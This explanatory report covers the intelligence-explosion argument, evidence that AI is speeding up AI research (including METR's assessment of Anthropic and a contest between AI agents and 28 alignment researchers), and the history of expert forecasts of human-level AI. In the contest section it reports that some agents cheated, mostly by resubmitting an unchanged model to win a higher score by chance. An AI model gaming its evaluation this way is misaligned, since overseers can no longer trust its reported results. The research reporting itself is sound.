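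A more intelligent machine might also be no better at designing machines. Plenty of brilliant people could not design a processor. Chalmers answered by restating the argument without intelligence. All it needs is some ability that increases the ability to produce more of itself, and he suggested programming. If people can write a program that is better than they are at programming, that program can write a still better programmer. (Alexander's theorem does not rule this out, because it ranks machines by the mathematics they know.)

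This version of the argument is easier to defend, but its conclusion is narrower. Runaway growth in programming ability would matter to most people only if it also brought other abilities, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers expected it to bring enough of them to be interesting, but admitted that nobody knew how many. A machine that programs superbly need not be wise or happy, though it might be good at creating systems that are.

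### Computing power and experiments

Good's argument treats design as a purely intellectual activity. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models on expensive computers and waiting for the results. Chalmers mentioned resources only briefly. He observed that most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of something, such as energy, but he expected there to be enough for many generations of machines.

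In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much this bottleneck matters by calculating how much faster researchers would have to work for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at the measurement group METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each has supplied half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra gives a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

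Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling the discoveries requires four times the work, and tripling them requires nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. She called this figure very uncertain, but noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

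On these assumptions, the need for experiments slows progress severely, since ten times as much work only doubles it. Progress doesn't stop, however, and a developer can reduce the slowdown by choosing experiments better. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, describes good research judgement as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computers. Ashby's account of intelligence as selection implies the same. If it is right, a machine with better judgement than its builders could keep improving even with a fixed stock of computers.

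### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In early 2025, machines showed little sign of speeding up their builders. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. METR started a new trial in August 2025, but more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

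By 2026 AI companies were reporting large gains. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a test in which each new Anthropic model tries to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, though in *When AI builds itself* it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity. Neither figure measures how much sooner better models arrive.

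METR tried to answer that question from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

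The public case is based on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

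The index estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under reasonable alternative methods of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

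METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes METR's estimates of progress in training methods and its analysis of bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing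 returns that would prevent further acceleration. This conclusion bears directly on Chalmers's third premise, but the public cannot check the analysis behind it.

There is some reason to think the estimate is not just corporate boasting. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator from figures in the private version of that document. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less cautious than the company on this point, and judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for such acceleration.

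Even so, according to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". People at the company still built the new systems, and AI helped them work faster. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense also requires each improvement to raise the pace again, so a single lasting doubling would not qualify. Cotra thinks such an explosion could happen very quickly, and several forecasters brought their dates forward after the assessment.

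### A contest with 28 researchers

Machines can be compared with their builders more directly by giving both the same research problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* with alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its builders intend. They chose ten common failures that already had tests, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and stating something the model has privately identified as false.

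For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of published research, proposed methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could read one another's results and worked until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on several tests by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, then combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to improve the model on every test. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

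The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

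The conditions favoured the agents, which saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably included some luck, and there were only about four human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that machines can search for methods faster and more cheaply than people, but it does not show who would do better if the researchers had the same feedback.

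In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable help. Human work still mattered, because both groups had read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on earlier human work. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%.

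Some agents also cheated. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

The result closest to Good's argument came from a smaller study in the same paper. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the improved version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A machine can therefore improve one that is more capable than itself, at least when it has a score to work towards. But Sonnet improved Opus's behaviour without making it more intelligent.

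### Judging which research is worth doing

The agents had a numerical score for every method they tried. Much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try before any score exists, and sometimes deciding what to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Four researchers rated each group of proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had rated with strong confidence and at least two points apart out of five. They estimated that another researcher would choose the same proposal as the raters 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

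That 60% is about 55 pairs out of 92, and coin tosses would do as well about once in 26 tries. Since it was the best result among many models, it is weak evidence that any of them had useful judgement. The gap between models and researchers is more convincing, but the sample is small, and each model's score has an error margin of about ten points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it.

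A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model in *TASTE* had put in much effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. The test also counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, so it cannot detect a model with better judgement than theirs.

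*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly addresses this last problem. It measures how well AI agents anticipate the research that people later publish. Experts also assessed work without knowing whether people or machines had produced it. Among ideas that did not match later research, they judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. This suggests that the models' choices were probably worse, not just unusual, although the human papers had an advantage because people had already completed the work.

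In late 2026, machines were better than many of their builders at finding a method once somebody had decided how to score it, but worse than experienced researchers at judging which projects deserved the effort. How much this weakness slows them down depends on how much time and computing a mistake wastes. Chen and colleagues' agents could make about 150 attempts because each took half an hour on a single processor. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and that studying them would take many long runs. A laboratory that can run only a few such experiments still needs people to choose them well.

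## The dates experts gave

Researchers have run many surveys on when machines will match or overtake people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identified 19, the earliest from 1972. Before then, predictions came from individuals, mostly founders of the field, who gave much earlier dates than most researchers did later.

### The early optimists

Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. This is a lower standard than most later forecasters used, because a machine can hold a five-minute conversation without being able to do anyone's job.

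On 14 November 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The speech, written with Allen Newell, was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958). Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for this, but Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that he predicted a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would take seriously within ten years.

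Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes it a forecast for 1980. Muehlhauser thinks it is less bold than it sounds, because Simon also expected people to keep many jobs through comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast. If there are too few machines to do both, it makes sense to give them the bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough ground, unusual problems or face-to-face service.

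The context doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, because comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything. But it does show that he didn't expect machines to be cheaper than people for every job, which AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires.

I. J. Good put several dates on his intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within a century at all. That put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than the central date he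 gave in 1959.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Darrach reported that other researchers thought fifteen years was more realistic.

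Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The article is unreliable. Darrach describes the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said that the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never gave a demonstration. Darrach also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that his real view at the time was a joke of his colleague John McCarthy's, that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. This is harder to check, since the earliest record of it that Muehlhauser found is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though his signed statements from the 1960s were already optimistic.

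Other scientists were more cautious. In 1963 Shannon thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

### The poll of 1972

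In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as a human adult. Michie believed there was no objective basis for such predictions yet, so one could only collect opinions.

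Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to only 62%. These are probably numbers of people, because if the first three are combined, the shares of 62 are 29%, 31% and 40%, close to Muehlhauser's figures.

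The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that people who had 35 years in mind may have rounded up to 50. If the middle group's real estimates were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Either date is decades later than those Simon and Good gave, so the famous optimists appear to have been unrepresentative of their field.

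That conclusion depends on a single poll about which little is known. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it is unclear even whether Michie ran it. But the best-known collection of forecasts contains eleven others from before 1980, and the poll had several times that many respondents.

Experts then mostly stopped giving dates. In the same collection, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, and he knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005. Later individual forecasts are more common but come from a narrow group. Of the 65 in the collection, 18 are from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 are from one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Surveys are much better evidence of what ordinary researchers think.

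### How a survey produces a date

The simplest method is to ask each person for the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, then take the median, or middle answer. Müller and Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013. The median was 2040, but the average was 2081 because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers can make an average decades later while hardly changing the median.

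AI Impacts collects three points from each person and draws a curve through them, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, fix each curve. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of the event within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 15 years passes almost exactly through all three points:

chance within t years = 1 − (1 + t/15) × e^(−t/15)

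The curve also gives a probability for all the other years, such as about 75% within 40 years. Most people's answers don't fit a curve this closely, so a program picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The next step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Here is an invented example with three respondents:

| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
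| 10 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 2% | 44% |
| 25 | 90% | 60% | 3% | 51% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

The experts' own 50% dates are 10, 20 and 100 years away, but their combined forecast reaches 50% just before year 25, a date none of them gave. When a newspaper reports that "researchers expect" human-level machines in a certain year, that year usually comes from this kind of averaging, which hides how far apart the individual forecasts are.

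Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve using the median shape and the median scale. They cite evidence that this is more accurate than averaging, and it is less sensitive to extreme answers. The choice of method makes little difference to the 50% date in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which is 2058 with medians and 2061 with averaging. However, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen.

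### Surveys from 2006 to 2019

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the meeting there that founded the field. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". According to the results that Müller and Bostrom obtained, 50 of the 123 people who answered said never, 50 said more than 50 years, and only 23 chose anything sooner. The demanding phrase "every other aspect" probably made some answers later, but an audience full of prominent AI researchers was far more pessimistic than the computer scientists of 1972.

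Two small surveys at specialist conferences produced earlier dates. In 2009, 21 people at a meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave machines a 50% chance of passing a Turing test by 2040 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave a median estimate of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample. They invited about 550 people and received 170 answers. For them, HLMI meant a machine able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts definition. The answers came from four groups:

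| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| The Greek association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median would have been nearer 2050 without the people at the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the answers and had chosen to work towards general intelligence. The overall median date was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The averages and medians leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% date.

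AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the figure was 122 years. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave 30 years for every task, while those with one from North America gave 74.

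Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population in the autumn of 2019. The 50% date from their 289 usable forecasts was 2060, almost exactly the same as three years earlier. But they had asked about an easier milestone, which only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, regardless of cost. If respondents had weighed the definitions carefully, they should have given an earlier date for the easier milestone, unless opinion had become more pessimistic in the meantime.

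Three years later, the same team went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. On the original, harder question, this group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the event had gone from 46 years away to 57. This is some sign that expectations had moved later, but with so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

### From 2022 to 2026

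In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers answered a new AI Impacts survey and gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2060. In October 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, 2,778 researchers answered, and the date was 2047. The forecast had shortened by thirteen years in about one year, after hardly changing in the previous six. The second survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

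Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 respondents also gave 22 years for machines to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years, or until 2050, for them to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The second date is three years after the one respondents gave for machines doing every task better than human workers. The two dates are consistent only if solving such problems isn't a task human workers do.

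The most recent of these forecasts comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

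People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, that AGI arrives this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it shows that ignoring the condition makes the 50% date several years too early.

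The panel expected more limited progress much sooner. The median expert thought that by 2030 a model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

| Year asked | Who | Respondents | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | 1 | A questioner identifies the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 |
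| 1957 | Simon and Newell | 2 | A computer is world chess champion | Within 10 years (1967) |
| 1960, often cited as 1965 | Simon | 1 | Machines can do any work a man can do | Within 20 years (1980) |
| 1965 | Good | 1 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life*; he denied it | 1 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1972 | Poll reported by Michie | 67 | Adult human intelligence | 50 years (2022) |
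| 2006 | Dartmouth conference | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | Every task; every occupation | 2061; 2138 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 289 | More than 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | Every task; every occupation | 2060; 2164 |
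| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 |
| 2026 | LEAP, eighth wave | At least 264, including superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

For surveys from 2006 and earlier, the date is the median answer. For surveys from 2012 onward, it is the year by which experts gave the event a 50% chance of happening. A later recalculation moved the 2016 survey's date for automating every occupation from 2138 to 2136.

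Müller and Bostrom mention a suspicion that predictions always cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Several rows fit this pattern, including the forecasts of 2012, 2023 and 2026, which were for 24 to 28 years later. The forecasts of 2016, 2019 and 2022 were for about 40 years later, so the pattern doesn't always hold. A forecaster in 2026 who says 2050 expects about as long a wait as Good did in 1970.

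### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, which is the best reason not to rely on either alone. AI Impacts asked separate random groups, 1,714 people about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Because the groups were random, it is also very unlikely that one just happened to be more optimistic. Most of the gap must have come from the wording or the surrounding questions.

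The 2016 survey contains an even plainer example of inconsistent estimates. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years. Yet for the occupation of AI researcher, the estimates were 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. An AI researcher's job presumably consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do that job.

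Grace and colleagues list several possible causes. After testing the questions, they suspected that some people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, though the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. The earlier questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and the last job to go may also have influenced the answers. For that last job, people most often suggested one in computing or mathematics. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume undisrupted science, but this difference probably explains little, since it is hard to believe that the other respondents were allowing for seven decades of disruption.

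The most likely explanation is that thinking about particular jobs brings obstacles to mind, while "every task" is too abstract to do so. If so, 2116 is the more considered answer, but not necessarily the more accurate one, because people who dwell on obstacles may underestimate progress. The two groups were much closer on when the chance would reach 10%, giving 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

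A smaller change of wording has a similar effect. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for an event to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are logically the same question, but in 2023 respondents who got the first version put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, and those who got the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019.

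Grace and colleagues also asked people what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median answer implied that human-level performance was 19 years away. Most of the evidence from 2023 therefore points to a date between 2040 and 2060, though the answers to the question about occupations fall far outside that range.

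### Who answers, and on what basis

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and leading critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He called it biased and a waste of time, and thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If others who shared his view also stayed away, the published dates would be too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to take part, and three did. Two of them expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's median, and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence of the suspected bias but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. It also left out the 25 who still refused, and any bias would come from the absence of people like them.

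AI Impacts has faced the same criticism on a larger scale, since only 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its lead researcher Katja Grace replies that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. Her team paid participants, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people with strong opinions about superintelligence had little more reason than others to respond. Of those who started, 95% finished. Each person received a random selection of the questions, which some critics mistook for respondents skipping most of them.

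The team also compared people who answered with people who did not. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the estimated date slightly earlier. The comparison covers only traits the team could look up, which do not include opinions about AI.

Another doubt is whether authors at machine-learning conferences represent AI as a whole. Grace and colleagues answered it with a separate 2017 survey, in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065 for a nearly identical question. The comparable figure for machine-learning researchers was 2057.

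The organisers concede more about the wording of their questions. One of Müller and Bostrom's experts complained that he could not say what a "typical human" is, and Müller and Bostrom later agreed that they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and it uses several versions of the important ones. These methods show how wording affects the answers but do not remove the effect. AI Impacts lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among its survey's weaknesses, and notes that individual answers differ so much that most must be very inaccurate.

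Some critics go further and say that AI researchers have no valid basis for such forecasts. Grace replies that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Respondents also make them quickly, since the whole survey takes about 15 minutes, and in 2023 only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about when machines would become smarter than people.

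## Why experts thought it was far off

Respondents to a fifteen-minute survey don't have to defend the dates they give, so the reasons for expecting a long wait come mostly from critics, interviews and official reports. The same half-dozen obstacles recur in these sources from the 1960s to the 2020s.

### Nobody understood intelligence

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but had provided no insight into intelligence itself and were on the wrong track. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three human abilities that he thought any analysis in a digital computer's language would leave out:

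- fringe consciousness, or being guided by things at the edge of attention, as when a chess player senses that one side of the board deserves a closer look;
- telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental;
- tolerating ambiguity, as when a listener understands a loose remark without pinning down every word.

He thought programmers could reproduce two of the four types of intelligent activity without these abilities, but that the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was "the little-understood human brain".

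Turing had already given the best reply, that the teacher of a learning machine can be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Dreyfus's own wording also left room for another approach to succeed. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart later described two opposed visions of the computer that went back to the early 1950s. One camp wanted to build a mind from symbols and rules, and the other wanted to model the brain and let the model learn. Dreyfus's 1965 criticism applies mainly to the first camp, and today's language models descend from the second.

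The argument was still common in 2019. In *Will there ever be a supercomputer that can think like HAL?*, Crossley and Kaplan (2019) wrote that what it would take to build such a machine was an open scientific question. They pointed out that a neural network might need millions of images, or tens of millions of driving trials, to learn what a person learns from far fewer. They hoped brain research would explain the difference.

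Nobody has fully explained how the brain learns language from so little text, and language models are still trained on vastly more than any person could read. But builders were able to supply that text, so ignorance about the brain matters much less than Dreyfus expected.

### Success at one task did not carry over

Dreyfus also thought that early successes had misled researchers, who assumed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so a program that handled simple ones could be extended to handle the rest. He liked to say that, by this reasoning, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. He had been scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one from MIT. The loss was embarrassing, but it did not refute his argument, because chess is only one task.

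People were making the same argument fifty years later. After the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December 2014 that AI could end the human race, *Hawking's fears stir debate* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) collected reactions for the news agency AFP. Mathieu Lafourcade, who works on AI and language at the University of Montpellier, said that chess programs already do better than people, but that this "doesn't mean they are more intelligent than us". Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science in New Zealand, wrote that AI experts know there is a huge gap between performing well at one task and performing well at all of them.

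In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, explained why outsiders overlook the gap between a program's performance on one task and its general competence. When a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners can safely assume that the person also knows whether a Frisbee is edible and whether a three-month-old baby could play. People assume the same of a program that writes that caption. In 2017 they were wrong, because the program could only write captions.

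The best evidence against this view at the time came from DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to its Go programs. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis recount in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) that AlphaZero used the same training method to reach grandmaster level at chess in 9 hours and to learn shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and Go in 13 days. But it trained separately for each game, and what it learned about chess did not help it play Go.

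This obstacle has shrunk more than almost anyone expected. A single language model can now write programs, translate and answer medical questions, and one that accepts pictures can answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. The remaining problem is that models' abilities are uneven. For example, they are good at finding research methods but weak at judging research proposals.

### Common sense could not be written down as rules

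In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave up on fully automatic, high-quality translation. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finds it. Readers know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary contains that fact, and a programmer who added it would still need to add millions of others.

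Dreyfus thought adding facts to a program would never be enough. A rule such as "boxes are bigger than pens" has exceptions, so the program needs another rule for when to apply it, and another for when to apply that one. People understand the situation they are in and notice what is relevant, apparently without working through such a list.

Programmers tested this in the 1980s with expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists. Some worked, such as XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment and, according to Denning and Lewis, was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year by 1986. But experts often could not explain how they did their work, and early medical systems made mistakes that no doctor would make.

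Douglas Lenat, whose AM and Eurisko programs had stalled, gave the boldest reply by trying to write common sense down anyway. He started the Cyc project in 1984, and it eventually held millions of everyday facts and rules. In American Scientist, Denning and Lewis judged 35 years after the project began that it had never succeeded in helping an expert system behave like a human.

Dreyfus was right about rules but too pessimistic about digital computers. Language models running on ordinary digital computers can tell which kind of pen is meant. They learned the sizes of boxes and pens in training, from text whose writers mostly took them for granted, rather than from facts their builders wrote down.

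Many researchers came to think that rules were needed after all. In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, members estimated how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit logic and rules. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half (AAAI, 2025).

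### Seeing and moving were harder than chess

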